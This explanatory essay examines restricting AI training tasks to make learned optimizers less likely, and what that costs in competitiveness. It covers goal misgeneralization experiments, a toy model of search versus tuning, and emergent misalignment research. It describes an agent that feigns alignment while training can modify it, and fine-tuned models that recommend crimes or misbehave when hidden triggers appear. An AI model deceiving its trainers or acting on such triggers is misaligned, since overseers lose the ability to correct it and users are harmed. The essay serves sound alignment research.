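# Restricting training tasks to make learned optimizers less likely, and what it costs in competitiveness

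## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Task restriction is a proposed safety measure in which developers train each AI system on a narrow range of tasks, in the hope that training will be less likely to produce a model that runs its own internal search for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) suggested it in two sentences of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and added that many narrow systems together might do what one general system would. Most of the paper is about the problem behind the suggestion, which is that a trained model may pursue a goal of its own, and this goal may differ from the one its developers intended.

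### How training can produce a model that searches

A neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than from code its developers write. The developers choose a structure with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a formula that scores the network's outputs. A training process, usually gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the score, makes the changes that improve it, and repeats this many times over the training data. In reinforcement learning, where the network chooses actions in an environment, the score is the reward those actions collect. Training selects one network, by its score, from the enormous number that the same structure could have become. Because the score depends only on outputs, a table of memorised answers, a set of rules of thumb and a planning algorithm all score equally well if they give the same outputs.

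On some tasks, a planning algorithm gives better outputs than the alternatives. A network could learn to predict the results of several plans and pick the one whose predicted result ranks highest by some standard encoded in its weights. Engineers have built networks that do this. For example, TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent, runs a tree search over its internal representation of the environment before it acts. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason in principle why training could not produce a similar algorithm in a network that wasn't designed to plan.

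A learned optimizer, also called a mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that searches internally through options such as outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the model. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent within it. The training process that selected the model is called the base optimizer. It is also an optimizer, since gradient descent searches through possible weights for ones that do well on the training objective. The learned objective is the standard that the learned optimizer applies in its own search. Developers write the training objective but not the learned objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good scores during training.

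Whether a model is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap does no searching. Its designer did the search earlier, by considering possible tools and settling on one that holds water in. Most image classifiers are like the cap, in that training has reduced their error but they do not optimize anything themselves. Behaviour is a poor guide because an observer can find some objective, however uninformative, that any given object maximizes. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximizes a score of 1 for doing what the cap does and 0 for anything else.

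Daniel Filan objected to defining optimizers by their internals when he interviewed Hubinger on the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that a definition based on behaviour ought to be easier to work with, because gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour and researchers know little about the insides of networks. Hubinger accepted the point about gradient descent, but replied that two models can behave identically throughout training, one by searching and the other by using a collection of heuristics, and then behave very differently in a new situation. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that favour some solutions over others with the same score (a preference for simple ones, for example). Hubinger thinks those biases bear on a model's internals, so estimating how often training produces optimizers requires asking what an optimizer looks like inside.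 This reliance on internals also makes the definition hard to apply. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues conceded that they had no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that the limited means of reading networks made it hard to tell whether a given model was one.

Hubinger and colleagues' main analogy is biological evolution, which roughly selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms, including plants, rely on heuristics that evolution has already tuned. Humans also plan, so they can do things without precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. Yet people care little about how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, the human brain is a learned optimizer, and human aims are the learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy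 to hold up under close scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen. It fits their own definition only loosely, since no one has found a single objective, explicitly stored in the brain, that a person's choices maximize.

They also express doubt about the definition itself in a footnote. Their ultimate fear is a system that pushes the world towards some coherent but unsafe end, and they assume that internal search gives a model enough structure to have a coherent end. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such an end. The doubt matters a good deal for task restriction, because preventing search leaves part of the danger in place if a model can pursue a coherent goal without it. Developers may also be giving up useful abilities to avoid something harmless if many models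 that search have no coherent goal.

### Unintended optimization and wrong objectives

Hubinger and colleagues raise two worries about learned optimizers. One is unintended optimization, where a system may come to run a powerful search that its programmers never asked for, which may lead it to take extreme actions outside its intended job. Even a learned optimizer that adopts the training objective can cause this problem, because training objectives are seldom perfect measures of what people want, and a strong search can exploit the imperfections.

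The other worry is that the learned objective is the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish inner alignment, the problem of matching the learned objective to the training objective, from outer alignment, the problem of writing a training objective that matches what the developers intend. Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither. If the developers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the blue door, fail altogether, or navigate skilfully to a red object. The last case is the one that concerns Hubinger and colleagues, because the agent's ability has carried over to the new mazes but the intended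 goal has not.

Experiments have since confirmed the example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Di Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent that learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right of the maze during training. When the experimenters placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and, given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, generally went for the gem.

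Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the gem experiment in five-by-five mazes, where training took little enough compute for them to produce more than 1,000 agents. In a batch of 100 that differed only in random seed (the number that fixes a network's starting weights and, here, the mazes it trains on), most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, while several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace these differences to how the network receives images, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent that had learned to spot its target in the green grid would choose a green line, and an agent that relied on the red grid would choose the gem.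 This explanation is only partial. In a simplified version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

These results show that a training score can fail to determine which goal a model learns, and that an arbitrary factor such as the random seed can then determine it. They are not evidence of learned optimizers, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured behaviour and did not look for search inside their networks. An agent with only a learned reflex to move towards a colour could have produced the same figures. A model can therefore learn the wrong target without being a learned optimizer, so ruling out learned optimizers would not prevent all such errors. Search adds the ability to work out new and effective ways of reaching the wrong target in situations that training never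 covered.

It also makes deception possible. On AXRP, Hubinger described an agent that wants to reach a green arrow but is rewarded in training for reaching the end of the maze. If the agent understood that it was being trained, it would go to the end of the maze for as long as training could still modify it, and go to the arrow afterwards. More training on the same mazes would not correct it, because it already does what the training rewards.

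In his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger keeps the 2019 worry but ties it to a particular kind of training. He thinks training on prediction alone is increasingly unlikely to produce a coherent misaligned model, and puts the chance of catastrophe by that route at 1 to 5 per cent. He is most concerned about large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. In early 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophe by that route at 20 to 25 per cent. On this account, a training programme that is narrow in subject could still be dangerous if its tasks are long and influence the world.

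### The suggestion to restrict tasks

If training tends to produce learned optimizers, developers can try to give them the right objectives or try to prevent them from arising. Hubinger and colleagues observe that prevention, where possible, may be better, and may also ease the outer alignment problem. A model that does not optimize might never pursue a flawed objective far enough to do serious harm, so a slightly flawed training objective could more often be good enough.

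Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favour search. In their toy model, training has to spread its effort over every kind of situation, while a search at run time can concentrate on the one at hand. They infer that one way to make learned optimizers less likely might be to "keep the tasks on which AI systems are trained highly restricted". For example, developers could build many individual AI services that together offer all the capabilities of a generally intelligent system, which might allow them to remain competitive with other approaches. Both suggestions are hedged with "might", and the passage contains no design, experiment or estimate of the loss in competitiveness.

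The 2019 passage relies on a single source for its part about services, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler argued that general intelligence could take the form of an expanding collection of AI services, including services that develop new services, with no need for a single general agent at the centre. An AI service delivers a bounded result for a defined task with bounded resources and time. Drexler's standard example, language translation, fits the 2019 passage imperfectly, because his translation system could train on text of indefinite breadth and draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry to translate better. Drexler keeps the service's task narrow, while the 2019 passage is about keeping the training narrow, and a developer could do either without the other.

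### Two kinds of competitiveness

A safety measure does little good if the developers who adopt it fall behind those who do not. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, illustrates this with the proposal to do nothing, which is safe in itself but leaves the world just as exposed to everyone else's systems. He divides competitiveness into two parts. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the safer training procedure without losing all of that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would meet the uses people have for advanced AI, such as filling the economic niches they want a general system to fill. A collection of services could fail on either count. The services might work as well as a general model but cost far more to build and maintain, or they might be cheap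 to build but do poorly on jobs that span several services.

Two of the proposals Hubinger compares involve narrow systems. In one, developers use human feedback to train an agent for a single domain, and also train it to halt when a situation differs too much from its training. He writes that this narrowness may make the system safer, since it relies less on unreliable generalization, but greatly limits its usefulness. The other proposal confines a model to abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. He writes that such a model might bring huge economic benefits through work like protein folding, but could not help align later AI systems, because its safety depends on its never modeling humans. In his view, whether narrow systems can compete depends on whether truly general AI is feasible and economically necessary. For that question he refers the reader to Drexler's report,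 which the 2019 passage also cites on this point.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for task restriction has five premises.

1. Training on varied tasks favours learned optimizers.
2. Training on narrow tasks therefore avoids learned optimizers, or makes them harmless.
3. Narrow AI services can together do what a general system does.
4. They can do it at comparable quality and cost.
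5. Combining the services does not bring the danger back.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that variety favours search. This supports the safety of narrow tasks less strongly than the word "therefore" implies, because search may help on a narrow task too. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network doesn't have to learn anything more elaborate. Chess is also just one game, yet they think a network that learned to play it well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The passage's claim is only that a learned optimizer is less likely on a narrow task. To claim instead that such an optimizer would be harmless, one would have to show that its search stays within the task, considering chess moves, for example, and not ways to affect the people who run the program.

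The premises about capability, quality and cost are separate claims, all from Drexler. Services might be able to do every task that a general system can do, but do some of them badly or at great expense.

Hubinger and colleagues do not say in this passage whether danger returns when the services work together, but later in the paper they name two places where a learned optimizer could still appear in Drexler's scheme. One is the service that performs the final task. The other is an intermediate service that develops other services, in which case its learned objective might influence whatever it builds. If developers also train the orchestrator, the component that splits a job among services and combines their results, it has to handle the full variety of jobs that they deliberately kept from each service.

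## What makes a training task narrow

Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting training tasks but do not define a restricted task. A task can be narrow in at least five ways, and one that is narrow in some ways is often broad in others.

A task has few distinct situations if its training data contain only a few cases that each need their own solution. This sense is closest to the 2019 argument that variety favours search. A task covers one subject if all its material comes from one field, such as medicine or chess. Its planning horizon is short if a model can choose well by looking only a little way ahead. It has little branching if each step offers few options, so the number of possible futures grows slowly. Finally, tasks differ in whether they require a model to predict what people will think or do.

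Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition of the number of situations, or instances, in an environment is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. They compare an environment that always has the same large-scale features but completely random details with one that contains two different categories of broadly similar instances. It is unclear which has more instances. They avoid the problem by holding variety constant at every level but one and considering only what happens as it changes there. A developer could use this method to say that ten maze layouts are more varied than two, but not to rank unlike tasks, such as chess and translation, and so could not use it to set a general limit on variety.

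The table compares six tasks in these respects.

| Training task | Distinct situations | Subject | Planning horizon | Branching | Must it model people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | A few thousand positions | One | At most nine moves | Little | No |
| One fixed maze | One | One | The length of the route | Little at each junction | No |
| Chess | More positions than training can cover | One | Up to a whole game | Dozens of moves each turn | Not if it learns by self-play |
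| Protein structure prediction | A different one for each protein | One | None, since it gives a single answer | Very many possible shapes | No |
| Driving | No two journeys alike | One | Seconds for steering, longer for routes | Continuous choices | Yes |
| Next-word prediction | Almost anything people write about | All | One word in form, often far more in effect | Thousands of possible words | Yes |

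Only tic-tac-toe is narrow in every respect. A fixed maze has only one situation, yet Hubinger and colleagues think training on it could still produce a learned optimizer. If the maze is long and complicated, listing every turn takes much more information than describing a general method for finding a path through any maze. A training process with a strong enough bias toward short descriptions might therefore produce a network that uses the general method and could solve mazes it had never seen.

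Chess has one set of rules and one board, but far more positions than a training run could include, so whether it is narrow depends on what one counts. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a varied task, and they suggest that search works well in chess, Go and shogi because these games are diverse and branching. A developer who confined a system to chess would restrict its subject but keep the features that are supposed to favour search. Networks trained only on chess, or on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, are therefore useful places to look for learned planning.

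In protein structure prediction, a network receives a protein's amino acid sequence and outputs its three-dimensional shape. As in chess, the task covers one subject but has an enormous number of possibilities. The network takes no actions, however, so it has no later steps to plan for. It might still predict better by comparing candidate shapes internally, which would make it a learned optimizer by the 2019 definition. But it would be searching over shapes, and it's hard to see how that alone would lead it to interfere with anything outside the task.

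Driving is narrow mainly in its subject matter. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that self-driving cars, unlike language models, do not need to train on a broad body of text. But Hubinger and colleagues use direct interaction with the real world as their example of a diverse environment, and a car on a public road also has to anticipate pedestrians and other drivers.

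Next-word prediction is a single training objective that involves almost every kind of task. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building general AI and superintelligence, mentions that some people call language models narrow because they are trained only to predict words. But those words come from proofs, recipes, legal arguments and conversations, and a model that predicts all of them well has to learn much of what their writers knew. If developers restricted each system to one training objective, they could still build the broadest language models in use.

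### Tasks that involve people

Hubinger and colleagues discuss whether a task requires modelling people as a separate question from how varied the task is. People often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization. It could then reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. For example, predicting a person's decision might require something like a copy of human judgement, including motives for preferring one choice to another.

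On this argument, a task can be risky even if its subject is narrow. A negotiating assistant for used-car dealers covers a tiny field but has to predict what buyers will accept. The source of the data matters too. Hubinger and colleagues note that when people generated the training data, a model of people may be a very good starting point for predicting it, even if the task never mentions them. Modeling human players would therefore help a chess network that learns by predicting their moves, but not one that learns by playing against itself.

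Hubinger's 2020 proposal for "STEM AI", a model confined to science, engineering and mathematics, relies on this sense of narrowness. Developers would also inspect the model's internals to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. He expects that a model without a detailed picture of how people behave would be much less able to trick its overseers. He also expects it to be less likely to become an agent itself, because he thinks modelling agents makes a model more prone to become one.

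He does not think the restriction is enough. In the limit of training, he writes, the best such models would probably have goals that put them at odds with humans, because resources and influence help with almost any objective. A model that considered only technical problems could also create other models that might consider things outside its subject. He therefore wants developers either to prevent learned optimizers altogether or to ensure that any that arise are myopic, meaning that they choose each output by a fixed standard rather than by its consequences. Narrow training in this proposal supplements other safety measures, and developers still have to interpret the network well enough to verify the result.

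Keeping information about people out of the data is also harder than the proposal implies. Textbooks, papers and computer code are human writing, so by the 2019 argument a model that learned science from them would have some reason to model their authors. Protein structures avoid this problem, because the pattern to learn comes from physics and chemistry. Mathematics could avoid it if a model learned from problems that a program generates and checks. But Michaud and colleagues observe that the best models at mathematics and coding also have broad knowledge of subjects such as Roman history and home cooking, which STEM AI would leave out of training.

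### Narrow jobs and narrow training

Most language systems built for a narrow job are still trained on broad data. Developers first train a general model on a very broad collection of text (pretraining), then adapt it to one job with further training on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). Michaud and colleagues describe this as the typical way to make a domain-specific model, with some notable exceptions. If varied training produces learned optimizers, a contract-reviewing model made this way could already contain one before fine-tuning begins.

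Cost and convenience partly explain this approach, but some narrow skills may also be hard to learn alone. Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which a network reports whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd or even. They defined four simple versions, each depending on four positions, and a combined version that depended on all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on the simple and combined versions together, 27 learned the combined one within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined version alone learned it within two billion. The simple versions probably help because a network that has learned them only needs to combine their four answers.

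Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know how common such strong effects are in real work. Their result is still a problem for task restriction, because a developer who wants a system with one skill may sometimes have to train it on several. Four simple puzzles were enough here, so the extra tasks need not cover the whole of human writing.

Another option is to train broadly and then remove what the job does not need. Michaud and colleagues also tried this, on networks that had learned two separate combined skills. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to one skill, but the other skill often remained, and a little further training restored some of what had been lost. The overlap between the two skills' neurons varied a lot with the random seed. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could delete more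 neurons and the unwanted skill stayed lost. The experiment used known skills that a simple test can measure. Removing a learned optimizer would be harder, since nobody would have a test for it and the wanted skill might depend on it.

### How far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread

Fine-tuning a general model on one narrow job can change its behaviour well outside that job. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and gives no warning. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of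 48 fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared.

The same thing happens in fields other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. But models fine-tuned on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned. So the bad content,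 rather than narrowness alone, caused the misalignment, and the narrowness of the data did not confine it to those fields.

Other models can give misaligned answers more often. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. These figures come from different questions and automated judges, so they are poor evidence about which model is more vulnerable.

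Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas that a model learns to imitate during pretraining, some of which are malicious or sarcastic. Strengthening such a persona makes bad car advice more likely, which is what the fine-tuning rewards, but it also changes the model's answers about banks and dictators. To test this, they looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal activity that had become more active after fine-tuning. One of them is strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding activity along this direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

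Nadaf's experiments support the idea that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers, presented once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful speaker, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking the resulting set of directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. However, blocking the identified directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour. In Nadaf's runs on insecure code, the security-course version produced at least as much misalignment as the plain one, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues reported may not hold for every model.

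A model could in principle learn to give bad advice in one field and stay unchanged in all others, but this narrow solution seems harder to reach through training. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that becoming generally misaligned takes smaller changes to the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, and that the general solution is more stable, as summarised in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and was clearly better behaved. They tested only one model and one dataset, so another method may still work.

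The type of narrowness affects how far a learned behaviour spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, arranged their data in a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four kinds of work (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one cell and tested them on all the others. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between kinds of work. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine, for example, would tend to tutor badly in sport too. If this pattern holds more widely, restricting a service to one kind of work contains a fault better than restricting it to one subject.

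Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways for a company to prevent the spread while customers fine-tune its models. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the spread, but also hindered learning on harmless tasks that called for behaviour very different from the original model's. The best overall method made the fine-tuning data less narrow by mixing in general examples, chosen because aligned models predict them much better than misaligned ones do.

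Mixing in good data can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on blends of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. With up to 90 per cent insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. But when the models were told to format their answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure examples, the rates rose to 22.3 and 31.2 per cent respectively, even for the blend with only 20 per cent insecure code. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were misaligned when it was a fishing trip. Narrow services are particularly at risk because their everyday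 inputs look like their fine-tuning data. A coding service could pass a general safety test, and then ordinary requests could trigger misaligned answers.

The size of the effect is less certain than the early results suggested. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training subject. On a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible rate), the averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and Qwen's may be low because the fine-tuning method reached only some of its components. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although it did increase discriminatory answers. Rao, Gong and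 colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code restored good behaviour, but in Rao and colleagues' experiments, such apparently quick recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

All of these experiments started with broadly trained models, so they do not test what happens when a network trains on a narrow task from scratch. Askin and colleagues came closest by pretraining a small network on artificial sequences, but that pretraining covered every subject and every kind of work in their artificial world, and only the fine-tuning was narrow. If Wang and colleagues are right about personas, a network that had seen nothing but code might have no malicious character to strengthen, and the effects of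 a fault in its training might be limited to code. Like the maze experiments, these results are not evidence of learned optimizers, because the researchers did not look for search inside the models.

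## Why varied tasks should favour learned search

The case for task restriction begins with the claim that training on varied tasks favours learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues supported this claim with theory rather than experiments, because they expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They used a toy model to make an argument about effort, and they also argued that a search procedure can be a short way to encode complicated behaviour. Later theorems about what an agent must know about its environment to reach many different goals also bear on the claim.

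### Measuring optimization in bits

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization by how far it narrows down a set of options, counting each halving as one bit. Suppose there are 1,024 possible policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Narrowing them to 512 takes one bit of optimization, and narrowing them to eight takes seven. A process that cannot tell those eight apart can guarantee a level of performance only if all eight reach it. Hubinger and colleagues infer that any such guarantee takes some minimum number of bits. If only eight of the 1,024 policies are good enough, the minimum is seven.

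Training can supply these bits by selecting a network whose fixed reactions are already good, or the network can supply them as it runs by comparing possible actions. In 2019 developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it, so Hubinger and colleagues thought it generally better for training to supply most of the bits and produce a network of well-tuned heuristics. They saw chess, Go and shogi as exceptions, where the best programs used learned heuristics to guide a hand-coded tree search.

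### The toy model

Suppose an environment contains N instances that each need a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The finished network can add x bits in each instance by searching, but training must use f(x) of its bits to produce a network that searches this well.

Training spends the rest of its budget, P − f(x), on tuning the network's reactions. Since the instances have nothing in common, it has to divide this amount among all N of them. The network's search does not have to be divided, because it applies in full to whichever instance the network meets. The total for each instance is therefore:

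(P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the value of x that makes this total largest, as long as f(x) does not exceed P. Giving every instance one more bit by tuning takes N bits of training, one for each instance, while doing it by search takes only enough training to build a searcher that is one bit stronger. If each extra bit of search is harder to build than the last, training should keep strengthening the search until the next bit would also take N bits of training, which is the point where f′(x) = N.

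Tuning takes more effort in a more varied environment, but search takes the same effort, so the best x rises with N. Hubinger and colleagues use this to explain why plants have simple behaviour. Evolution has to spread its tuning over every situation a plant might be in, whereas an animal with a nervous system can work out some of its behaviour as situations arise.

### A worked example

Hubinger and colleagues do not give a formula for f, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a network that does not search needs no extra bits, so f(0) = 0. Any search takes 2,500 bits to set up and a further x² bits to reach strength x, so f(x) = 2,500 + x² for x > 0. The 2,500 bits represent the machinery that even a weak search needs, such as a way to list options and predict their results.

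At search strength x, adding one more unit of search uses about 2x units of the training budget, so the best strength is x = N/2. The total for each instance is then P/N + N/4 − 2,500/N, compared with P/N for a network that doesn't search. Search raises this total only when N/4 is greater than 2,500/N, so N must be above 2√2,500, or 100. The budget P does not appear in this condition, so it affects only whether training has enough budget to produce the search.

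The table gives the totals for a budget of 10,000 bits.

| Instances (N) | Best strength of search (x) | Bits per instance with search | Bits per instance without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 162.5 | 200 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 75 | 87.5 | 66.7 |
| 400 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 25 |

With 400 instances the best strength would be 200, but that would take 42,500 bits. With 10,000 bits, the strength can reach at most √7,500, or about 86.6. Reaching it uses all the bits, so the network relies on search alone.

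Suppose a developer splits the 400 instances among eight services, with 50 instances and 1,250 bits of training each. Every service is below the threshold of 100 instances, so training does not favour a learned optimizer, as the developer intended. But each instance gets only 1,250/50 = 25 bits, compared with 86.6 from the general system. To match that by tuning, the services would need 400 × 86.6 bits, or about 34,600, which is 3.5 times the general system's budget.

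Splitting the system into services does not itself reduce performance in this example, since a single system that could not search would also provide 25 bits. The services do worse because they give up search. Training has to build search only once for the general system, which uses it in 400 instances, while each service would need its own search and could use it in only 50. This sharing draws training towards search and also makes the general system more efficient. The argument that narrow services are safer therefore also implies that they will struggle to compete on cost.

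The size of the penalty depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With a budget of 100,000 bits, the general system can use the full 200 bits of search and reaches 343.75 bits per instance. The services would need 137,500 bits to match that, only about 1.4 times as much. The toy model gives a reason to expect a penalty, but measuring its size requires comparing real specialist and generalist models.

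### How the assumptions hold up

Hubinger and colleagues say their model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", including that every instance needs a completely different policy. Real tasks overlap, which can remove the need for search. If the 400 instances fell into 20 groups that each needed only one policy, training could give each policy 500 bits without any search. A task can therefore look varied and still do little to favour learned optimizers.

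Because of overlap, the way a developer divides the work also matters. If each of the eight services had to handle some instances from all 20 groups, each would have to learn all 20 policies from its own 1,250 bits, which allows 62.5 bits per policy instead of 500. Splitting the work this way would be a serious disadvantage even though no system searches.

Another assumption is that the number of bits needed to build a searcher does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify it by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, though they accept that the number won't be completely independent of N. The assumption may fail because a search has to predict the results of its options, which may require knowledge of the particular instance. If this knowledge takes ten bits per instance in the worked example, the threshold rises from 100 instances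 to about 122, and the general system has room for only about 59 bits of search for its 400 instances. If it takes more than about 17 bits per instance, the general system would do better without search.

The toy model also assumes that training can pick the best x directly, but gradient descent reaches a solution through many small changes, most of which have to improve the score. A large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score, so training may have no gradual route to it. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. In the worked example, the first 2,500 bits do not improve the score until all of them are in place. Greater variety increases the benefit of a finished search but does not necessarily make it easier to reach.

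How easily training can produce learned search depends partly on the network's design. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more likely in larger networks and in those that can store intermediate results. A model that learns a separate answer for every input can never be a learned optimizer, however varied its tasks. They also suggest that developers could write the search by hand and let training supply only the objective, which would make it less useful for the network to learn its own search. Developers can therefore discourage learned search in ways other than restricting tasks.

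Finally, a network can do only a limited amount of computation each time it runs, which limits x. If the limit were 20 bits in the worked example, the threshold would rise to 145 instances, and the general system would provide 37.75 bits for each of its 400 instances instead of 86.6. Reasoning models have a much looser limit because they write out their working before they answer, so they can compute for longer and refer back to earlier steps. Hubinger and colleagues expected storing intermediate steps like this to favour learned optimizers, and expected penalties on computing time to discourage them. Drexler's definition of an AI service includes bounded time and resources, and by this argument those bounds could make a service safer whether or not its task is narrow.

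### The compression argument

The second argument relies on training's tendency to favour simple solutions. Developers sometimes encourage this, for example by penalising large weights or making parts of a network share them, but neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without these measures. If a task requires very complicated behaviour, a search procedure may be the simplest way to encode it, because the network can store a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves.

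Hubinger and colleagues expect this effect to be strongest in tasks whose details vary widely but whose general features stay the same. In chess, for example, the same tree search, guided by heuristics, works well in every position. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise probably couldn't compress its answers at all, because they have no structure in common.

Overlap between instances has a different effect in each of the two arguments. A network has less need to search if many instances have the same answer, because it can store that answer once. But if the answers differ and follow from the same rules, as with chess positions, a search that uses the rules may be much shorter than a list of the answers.

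Even a single task instance can be enough to favour learned search, which makes task restriction harder. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a fixed maze. Suppose the route passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each and follows no pattern. A list of turns takes 10,000 bits, while a general path-finding program might take a few thousand and would be no longer for a larger maze. If the route has only 100 junctions, the list takes 100 bits and is almost certainly shorter than the program. The advantage of search here therefore depends on the complexity of the solution rather than the number of instances. The toy model misses this risk because it gives search no advantage when there is only one instance. To avoid the risk, a developer would also have to restrict how complicated the solutions can be, which would rule out many of the jobs that people want AI to do.

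Network size has an uncertain effect. A developer of narrow services might choose small networks because they cost less to run. Hubinger and colleagues argue that limited size pushes training to compress, which favours search, but also that a larger network can represent more algorithms and so is more likely to contain one that searches.

The compression argument is weaker for real training than for an ideal process that looks for the shortest program. Hubinger and colleagues say it is less clear how far realistic training methods would select for learned optimizers. A network with millions of weights has ample room for 10,000 turns, so it may have little need to compress them. A stored list is also faster to use than a path-finding program, so a limit on run-time computation favours the list. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest, as a speculative conjecture, that neither the smallest circuit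 of logic gates that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can be a learned optimizer.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

A network that searches among actions needs some way to predict their results. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned the information needed for such predictions. The proof does not depend on how developers built or trained the agent.

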